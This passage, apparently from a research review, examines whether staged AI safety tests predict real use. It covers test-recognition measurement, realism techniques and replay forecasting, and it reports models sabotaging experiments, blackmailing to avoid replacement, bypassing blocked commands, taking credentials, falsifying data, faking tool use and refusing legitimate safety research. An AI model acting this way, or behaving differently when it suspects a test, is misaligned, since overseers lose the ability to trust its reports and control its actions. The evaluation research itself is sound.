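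Fixed options also leave out much of what a careful agent would do with a suspicious order, such as check the instruments, ask a colleague or wait. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options don't include asking for more information, so an adviser who would have checked first has to pick a threat, an attack or no escalation. For the forged alarm message, similar options would hide the difference between a model that verifies orders and one that refuses them all.

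Models also don't always act as they answer. Some of Cartagena and Teixeira's agents refused in words but acted anyway. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to their gambles may not predict what agents do, and cite other research in which models' stated preferences corresponded only weakly to their actions. Researchers could test this directly by describing the Moon habitat to Grok 4.6 in a multiple-choice question, including the forged message and the trusted channel. If it chose to keep the air on, its answer would contradict what it did in all 15 of its lethal episodes with the trusted channel.

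## Whether models recognise staged scenarios as tests

A model is unlikely to mistake a multiple-choice question about a Moon habitat for a real emergency. Grok 4.7 also mentioned a simulation in three quarters of its reasoning traces from Habdank's simulated habitat, although simulations are meant to be more convincing. Test recognition can explain why a model looks safer in a control room than in a warehouse only if the setting changes how often the model recognises a test and that recognition changes its behaviour.

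### Four ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes. Usually a second language model searches the first model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. Developers publish the resulting rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. These rates are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

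Researchers can also show the model a transcript, or wait until the end of a session, and ask whether it was a test or real use. The answer shows what the model can work out when asked, but not whether it considered this during the task.

A newer model can identify tests more often when asked but mention them less often unprompted, so counting only unprompted remarks can make it look less aware than its predecessor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

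A third method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers can build one much as Cahyono and Subramanian built their direction for high stakes:

*v* = average activations for prompts that mention a real user − average activations for prompts that mention an evaluator

The probe's score for a new prompt is how far the model's activations on that prompt lie along *v*. A low score means that the model recognises the prompt as a test, or at least that its activations resemble those for prompts about evaluators. A probe doesn't need the model to say anything, but it may only be detecting something that often accompanies tests, such as an exam-like layout.

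Finally, researchers can add or subtract a direction like *v* while the model runs, which is called *steering*. If the model then behaves differently, that is evidence that the direction causally affects behaviour, but steering may do this without changing the model's belief that it is being tested.

### Where the measures disagree

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* studied six open models using probes and a judge of their written remarks, and used steering on four of them. The probes came from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation. The study then tested whether the probes could distinguish real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection from questions in an honesty benchmark.

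Every model had at least one layer where the probe scored above 0.7. This means that, given one benchmark question and one real conversation, the probe ranks them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length, which may have helped the probe, although the matched pairs used to build it make this less likely.

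The judge found no sign of test awareness in 93.9 to 99.8 per cent of the models' answers. Probe scores did not predict which questions would prompt a remark about being tested. Their correlation with judge scores stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models, random directions produced a higher peak.

The correlation is weak partly because of a floor effect: the models made so few remarks that even a perfect probe couldn't correlate strongly with them. Even if every remark had come from the questions with the most test-like scores, the correlation would have been only about 0.41 for the model that made the most remarks and 0.07 for the one that made the fewest. But the floor effect doesn't explain why random directions did about as well as the probe.

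Steering did get the models to talk about tests, raising the average judge score by up to 0.2 points in one model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in a third, on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, responded erratically and sometimes produced empty answers. So the direction can make a model talk about tests, but we can't use it to tell when a model will do so without steering.

Training can also change how often a model remarks on being tested without much change in the probe. In the larger of two Olmo models, the internal direction stayed almost identical through the last stages of training, while the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent in the final stage. The model may talk about tests more because it has learned to reason aloud more.

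None of these comparisons has a record of what the model actually recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it was written, using ten probes and two newer kinds of interpretability tool. The best version of each method reached a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. On one set, all three were close to guessing.

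The section sign is also an imperfect measure of recognition. The model added it to 99.7 per cent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5 per cent on HarmBench and none on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the rate rose to 94 per cent on HarmBench but only 6 per cent on AgentHarm. The model had evidently not learned to use the sign reliably in agent tasks, so it may have recognised some tests without adding the sign.

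### Real coding sessions as a comparison

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research at an AI company. Each model worked as a research assistant on tasks such as preparing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the assistant was itself the model to be changed.

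The tests used Petri, a tool in which another language model plays the users and makes up the responses from the assistant's software tools. Petri's ordinary simulations could include suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses. To make the simulations more realistic, Souly and colleagues inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and the pattern of its requests.

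They also needed real sessions for comparison, and used records of Claude Code from inside the Institute. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the team ran those tasks again in the simulator. This produced three collections:

| Collection | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions | ordinary coding work | real |
| Re-created sessions | the same coding work | simulated |
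| Sabotage tests | AI research with a chance to sabotage it | simulated |

If models can tell the re-created sessions from the real ones, something in the simulated environment must reveal the difference, such as an implausible user or a fake error message. Souly and colleagues call this environment-driven awareness. If models find only the sabotage tests suspicious, they are probably reacting to the task itself, which is task-driven awareness.

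The three Claude models could hardly tell the re-created sessions from the real ones. When shown one of each, most identified the simulation less often than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. All three did much better when the simulated session was a sabotage test. Their stated reasons were often that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

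This is good evidence that models can recognise a test from its task even when the simulator doesn't reveal it. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulations it had taken part in, so a model might have noticed a difference in writing style. But that difference was also present for the re-created sessions, where it didn't help much.

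Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 per cent when it reasoned first. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. But when asked, Opus recognised the tests at least as well as Sonnet did. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team had no access to its reasoning.

A model may also remark that a scenario could be a test without believing that it is one. Models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real. The rate of such remarks also depends on which conversations researchers count. The model running the simulation could go back and try a different approach when the assistant became suspicious, so a count based only on the final version would miss earlier suspicions.

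Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, so they couldn't tell whether recognising a test prevented it. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, and refused safety research more often than general research, such as improving a model's mathematics. They also mentioned tests more often in safety research, which might suggest that suspicion led to refusal, but they usually gave other reasons, for example that an AI shouldn't help to train itself or that a model ought to be able to report wrongdoing.

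### Why a dangerous job may look like a test

Souly and colleagues point out that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't give to models yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test, even if the simulator is made more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result from open models, whose awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

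Souly and colleagues also reply that a test still represents real use if the same task would make a model equally suspicious there. In that case, a model that suspects a test in the simulated control room would also suspect one in the real control room, and would behave the same way in both.

Real requests can also lead a model to mention that it might be being tested. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, its responses raised this possibility in 9.5 per cent of its WildChat conversations, compared with 0.5 per cent of AgentHarm tasks. Some of the WildChat users may have been testing the model, since people do try out tricks on chatbots, but those conversations were still real use.

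The reply works best for a company that runs a reactor and has a score from a simulated one, but it doesn't help the warehouse company. If the model resisted forged orders in the control room because the job looked like a test, and warehouse work doesn't look like one, the score won't transfer to the warehouse, even if it accurately describes how the model behaves in real reactors.

The reply also depends on suspicion staying the same over time. An agent that had worked in a real plant for months, with consistent records and colleagues who remembered last week, might stop suspecting anything. Once companies commonly gave agents such work, newer models would have less reason to be suspicious from the start. An old score from a suspicious model would then be out of date.

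### Whether recognition changes conduct

Researchers can study the effect of recognition by comparing runs in which a model says it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't. Anthropic did this in its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, where models at invented companies could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. But the comparison was not randomised, so the same line of reasoning might lead a model both to take the scenario seriously and to blackmail, even if neither causes the other.

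The follow-up had a less clear result. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 3.1 Pro a research agent that objected to an experiment its team had approved. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It suggested that the scenario might be an evaluation in 12 runs, and sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The sabotage rate was therefore 8 percentage points higher in the runs where it suggested this, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −36 to +53, so recognition could have made sabotage much more common, made it much less common or had little effect.

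Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test most often, and it also accounted for 11 of the 12 secret interventions across all the models. If suspicion made models behave better, we would expect the opposite. But Lynch and colleagues had adapted the scenario partly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison with other models is weak.

Steering allows a more direct test because researchers choose the runs in which to increase or reduce the suspected cause. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also described an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about tests and misbehaved more.

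Results from open models are less consistent. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) steered several of them towards and away from test awareness. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the effects on safety differed between models in size and direction.

A more basic problem with interpreting these experiments is that a direction associated with tests may also act on refusal directly. If so, steering would change the model's behaviour even if its beliefs about the test made no difference. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

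Researchers identified the individual neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which the model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity in the reasoning that didn't mention a test. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

Refusals also fell on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test in either condition, so the disappearance of such remarks can't explain the drop there. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, the refusal rate on these questions fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5 per cent.

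Feng and colleagues then ran the intervention again, this time preserving the part of the neurons' output that lay along a direction known to control refusal. The difference between the two interventions shows how much the neurons acted on refusal directly. They divided the total fall in refusals like this:

| Possible route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Remarks about tests disappear | 4 to 10% |
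| The neurons act directly on refusal | 48 to 57% |
| Unspoken awareness weakens, or something else changes | 39 to 47% |

The remarks may have had no effect, because the margin of error for their share of the fall includes zero. Recognition, spoken or unspoken, can account for at most about half of the fall, and possibly much less, since the last row also includes changes unrelated to tests. These results come from one fairly old model's refusals of harmful requests, and the shares could be different for a newer agent that receives a forged order.

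Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which inserting or deleting statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, which also suggests that the remarks themselves matter little. Recognition may still affect behaviour, though, because a model may act on a belief it never writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) trained models to use a feature of the Python programming language more often in test-like situations. After the researchers removed every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, the model still used the feature 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. The experiment shows that silent recognition can change behaviour, but because these models were trained to act differently in tests, it doesn't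 show how often this happens in ordinary models.

A model's compliance may also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on requests from FORTRESS, the national security benchmark. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it concluded that a request tested its ability to follow instructions than when it concluded that the request tested its limits. Because the model again reached these conclusions on its own, more harmful requests may have prompted both the conclusion that its limits were being tested and the refusal.

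Still, the result is a reason not to assume that recognising a test always makes a model more careful. A model might take a simulated warehouse for a test of competence and a simulated reactor for a test of safety. It could then recognise both as tests equally often, yet be more willing to obey a forged order in the warehouse.

### Making tests harder to recognise

If recognising a test distorts a model's scores, more realistic tests should help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tries two ways of making Petri's simulations more convincing.

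The first technique is *critique refinement*. Before each step, the simulator drafts the next user message or software output. A copy of the model under test then criticises anything that looks staged, the simulator rewrites the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the simulator developed four drafts in parallel, with two rounds of criticism each. The second technique, DISH, runs the model inside software that people use for coding, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

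Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by showing the model under test pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asking it which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the simulated transcript. If the model couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

| Model | General tests: ordinary Petri | General tests: critique refinement | Coding tests: ordinary Petri | Coding tests: DISH |
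|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, though only two of DISH's gains, those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are statistically significant. In the coding tests, the two techniques together did better than either alone. For GPT-5.5, the combination reached 9 per cent. So even the improved simulations usually looked less real than the real transcripts.

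Some of that gap comes from the tasks, because many of the simulations involved drastic events that rarely come up in ordinary use. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore used the Institute's approach and started new simulations from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two techniques still scored below 20 per cent.

The older Claude models that Souly and colleagues tested performed close to chance on a similar comparison. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the difference could also come from the two teams' use of different simulators, transcripts and questions. Either way, researchers can't assume that a simulation that fooled one model will fool its successor.

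The models' remarks about testing fell towards zero with more rounds and parallel drafts, but the models could still identify most of the simulations when asked. A benchmark designer who relied on the remarks alone would think the problem had almost disappeared.

More realism also changed the models' behaviour, though not always in the same direction. With critique refinement, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced sabotage to almost nothing.

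Critique refinement also changed the tests themselves, so the three increases may not simply be misbehaviour that recognition had been suppressing. Harmful requests became subtler and built up more gradually, which seems to have made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to go along with them. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was often a drastic reaction, such as emailing a regulator without permission, to a blunt provocation. The realistic tests no longer contained those provocations. GPT-5.5's simulations also followed their instructions less closely, and their score for doing so fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1.

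In a domain swap, researchers could avoid much of this by making the surroundings more convincing and leaving the forged message unchanged. They would have to make the control room and the warehouse equally convincing, because improving only one would introduce a new difference between the settings. Other teams simulate less by building tests from records of real use.

### Recognition in different settings

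*Propensity Inference* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether recognition varies by setting. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues placed models in 11 simulated environments, with jobs such as filtering spam, reviewing security alerts and choosing messages for a chief executive to read. A language model then checked a sample of the transcripts for any suspicion, however uncertain, that the scenario was a test. It found such suspicion in about 10 per cent of the sampled transcripts in some environments and 81 per cent in another.

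This range is wide, so the staging of a test can probably greatly affect how often a model voices suspicion. But the range doesn't measure the effect of subject matter, because the environments differed in their tasks, tools and length, and several were versions of the same office scenario. The rates also combine models in different proportions. Almost all the genuine cases came from Claude models, because the researchers checked the positive results for other developers' models and found them mistaken or ambiguous.

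Järviniemi and colleagues also considered estimating whether suspicion changed the models' behaviour, but their data provided no strong evidence either way. Souly and colleagues showed that the kind of task can change recognition, and some of the steering experiments suggest that recognition can change behaviour. A setting could therefore plausibly affect a safety score through recognition, but these studies don't show that it does, or how much of the gap between two particular settings comes from recognition.

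In the simplest case, recognition has the same effect in both settings, and its contribution is a product:

contribution to the gap = (difference in recognition rates) × (effect of recognition on attack success)

As an invented example, suppose a model recognises the test in 60 per cent of control-room runs and 20 per cent of warehouse runs, and recognition lowers the attack success rate by 10 percentage points. If the attack success rate is 12 points higher in the warehouse runs, the difference in recognition accounts for 0.4 × 10 = 4 of those points, or a third of the gap.

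Recognition contributes nothing to the difference between scores if either part of the product is zero, which could happen even if models recognise tests very well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes in Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. If a model recognises the simulated control room and the simulated warehouse equally often, recognition may make both scores too low, but in this simple case it can't explain the difference.

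A direct test would vary both the domain and whether the model recognises the scenario as a test. Researchers would run the same forged order in the control room and the warehouse, with and without an intervention on recognition, and measure recognition in more than one way. They would also need Feng and colleagues' check that the intervention doesn't act on refusal directly, and genuine orders to show whether the model had simply become more obedient. If recognition caused the gap between the two settings, the gap should shrink when the model stops recognising the test.

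## Checking staged results against real use

Even if a domain swap showed that a forged order fails equally often in two simulated workplaces, the warehouse company wouldn't know whether either result predicts what the agent will do in a real cold store. To find out, somebody has to make a prediction from a test and count what happens in real use, measuring both the same way.

### Replaying real conversations

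*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI checked staged results against real use for ChatGPT. The researchers took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or writing hateful content. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave in real use. After its release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations.

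The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, outside developers' applications, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it represents ordinary chat rather than agents at work.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, though after the model's release. Here are seven of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies:

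| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

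OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

A much simpler forecast did about as well as replay. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate on 9 of the 20 behaviours and was slightly better on average, by the score the researchers had chosen in advance. Replay was more useful for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer on 8 of 11, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

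The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

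Changes in what people asked therefore mattered less than flaws in the copied software. But ChatGPT conversations a few months apart differ much less than control room work differs from warehouse work, so subject matter may still be important.

The forecasts may also look more accurate than they are, because the same grader produced both sets of rates. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie, it will miss that kind both before and after release, and the two rates will match.

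### Hard tests and ordinary use

The same study checked whether OpenAI's usual safety tests predicted real use. These tests contain real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so they are much harder than ordinary conversation. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on harassment in response to 21 per cent of the relevant test prompts, but in only 0.06 per cent of its replies in real use. OpenAI warns readers not to treat these scores as the rate at which a model breaks the rules in real use.

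The tests could still be right about whether a problem was getting better or worse. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the hard tests predicted it in 7.

Much of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard tests seven times. With the smaller changes included and extremism still left out, replay was right 17 times out of 24 and the hard tests 16 times. So a hard test can overestimate the real rate by a factor of hundreds and still be nearly as good as replay at showing which of two models is safer. But this evidence covers only successive models from one developer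 in one product.

Replay was less accurate when the conversations came from a different source. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is the warehouse company's problem in a mild form, since the forecast comes from one population of conversations and the outcome from another, but both populations were people chatting with ChatGPT.

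### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may edit files or query a service that has changed since the original session. If researchers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what a judge would get by guessing.

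OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each took over the final part of every task. OpenAI also put both models through staged tests, which allows a comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staged: retried or bypassed a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
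| Staged: worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Staged: attacked a planted server outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Staged: caused an unintended outcome in simulated workplace software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay: serious misbehaviour in real coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra was safer than Sol in both the staged tests and the replay, but the difference was smaller in the replay. Astra misbehaved about a third as often as Sol in two of the staged tests and never in the other two. In the replay, it had about half as many serious cases as Sol. The difference was smaller still for milder misbehaviour, which occurred in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 per cent of Sol's.

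Readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the zeros in the staged tests. In the replayed tasks, Astra took a secret credential from a running service without asking, and in another case it altered a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. Astra did better than Sol overall, but it searched for credentials more often.

Some of Astra's lead may come from how OpenAI measured misbehaviour. A monitor read the models' reasoning, where Astra tends to reveal less than Sol. The replay is also a forecast of Astra's behaviour after release, not a record of it.

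Replay also doesn't completely prevent models from recognising tests. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of replayed tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases. Recognition was hardly a problem in ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised almost all of the conventional tests.

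### Failures outside the tests

Some failures appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it got around restrictions meant to contain it. Existing tests had not predicted this, and earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It reports that improving the model on the new tests also made it safer in use, but gives no figures.

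One of these failures closely resembles a prompt injection. The user had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the model followed a public project's instructions to publish them. Nobody had planted those instructions as an attack, but the model still followed a document instead of its user, which is what an attacker tries to make it do.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI built the planted-server test in the table above after this incident.

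Many of these failures resemble behaviour that staged tests had already elicited. In Sehwag and colleagues' PropensityBench, agents under pressure took forbidden shortcuts to finish a job. OpenAI similarly attributes most misbehaviour in its coding sessions to eagerness to finish and a loose reading of what the user has allowed. The independent evaluator METR had also found OpenAI's o3 model gaming its scoring in 0.7 per cent of test runs on one set of tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Calculator hacking is a similar behaviour seen in real use.

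The more dramatic behaviour in staged scenarios, such as blackmail or secret sabotage, has no clear counterpart in the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. Neither model reached that level in the replay, and OpenAI says its monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in cases invented to test the monitor. Finding no such actions in 54,218 tasks suggests they are rare, but the true rate could still be up to about one in 18,000.

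Developers also have to notice a failure before they can count it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. That could work well when an agent annoys its user, but the user may not react at all when an agent quietly obeys a forged message.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

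Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that contrived scenarios support only weak conclusions about how models behave. The evidence largely supports them on how often a behavior occurs. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise treat METR's cases of cheating as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common cheating is.

Small changes to a scenario can also change the result a lot. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). The rate depends on how carefully people write the instructions, so neither figure shows how often Astra attacks outside targets in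 general.

The criticism applies to reassuring results too. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

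Defenders of staged tests reply that no other method can safely observe rare and dangerous conduct. Real use would reveal it eventually, but only after somebody had been harmed. Replay is safe but needs huge samples. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 30 million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

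This reply is persuasive for attacks in particular. The 20 behaviours in the ChatGPT study did not include obeying planted instructions, and ordinary conversations probably contain few attacks. In the formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *h*, records of use can help a company estimate how many attacks arrive (*N*). But someone has to stage attacks to estimate the chance that each one succeeds (*p*) before attackers learn it.

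Agents may misbehave in simulations because they know that nothing is real. The Institute couldn't rule this out for Astra, which often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. But the Institute points to real security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before overstepping their limits, so an agent that would never knowingly attack a real company could still attack one by mistake.

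The warehouse company could combine the two approaches by recording a few weeks of the agent's actual work, with a person in control of the alarm, then inserting forged orders into copies of those sessions and replaying them with simulated tools. OpenAI did part of this when it replayed its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools, as did Souly and colleagues when they re-created real Claude Code sessions in a simulator. The company would get an attack success rate for its own vocabulary, procedures and software, and wouldn't have to rely on one from a test set in a reactor. It should also insert genuine orders to check for over-refusal.

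### How a nuclear regulator tested its simulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with research on people. Much of its guidance on control rooms drew on studies from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues warn in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (2023) that such findings may not generalise to nuclear plants. Experiments with working operators are expensive and hard to arrange, so the Commission and the University of Central Florida trained students to act as reactor operators on a simplified simulator.

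Students lack an operator's knowledge of the plant, so the experiments covered only tasks that rely on rules and practised skills: checking, detection and carrying out a response. Detection was the hardest task and produced the highest workload in every session, on both desktop and touchscreen.

The Commission then ran a fourth experiment with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator that reproduced the whole control room. A former operator on the research team played the senior operator, which kept the sessions similar to each other and to the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues report that this experiment further validated the earlier findings. Those findings were about workload and performance on fairly simple tasks, so they don't show that students could stand in for operators who have to diagnose an unfamiliar accident. The final experiment tested whether results carried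 over to a more realistic simulator, not to a working plant.

An equivalent study of NRT-Bench would move the agents from its text-based plant to a simulator used to train human operators. The researchers would keep the models, forged messages and scoring the same, and a person would play the supervisor from a script. Before starting, they would predict each model's attack success rate and the ranking of the models, and state how large an error would count as failure. They would also need sessions without an attacker, to identify models that can't read the new displays.

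This would be easier than the Commission's task in one respect, because the same model can work in both simulators with no memory of the first, whereas the students and the former operators were different people. But models change much faster than people do, so researchers would have to repeat at least part of the validation for each new model. In Habdank's Moon habitat, for example, an attack that nearly always worked on GPT-5.6 almost never worked on GPT-6.

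### Reactors and aircraft

Language-model agents with authority over a reactor or an aircraft seem to have no record of real use. Without one, nobody can replay their past work or check a forecast against later events, so a low attack success rate in a simulated control room is an untested prediction about real use.

The Grok agents that cut off the astronauts' air in simulation show that a model can do this while it receives true readings, so a plant operator should design for that possibility even if its frequency is unknown. Successes in simulation are less useful because they don't rule out rare failures or failures under untested attacks. If an agent resists every attack in 300 independent runs, those attacks could still succeed up to about 1 per cent of the time, which may be acceptable for frozen food but not for a reactor. A real attacker might also try something else.

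Researchers could also start building a record without giving the agent any control. The agent could receive live data from a plant and recommend actions while human operators ran the plant without seeing its recommendations. Comparing those recommendations with the operators' decisions would show how the agent handles ordinary work in a real plant. Emergencies and forged orders would be too rare to learn much from, so researchers would still have to stage them in a simulator.
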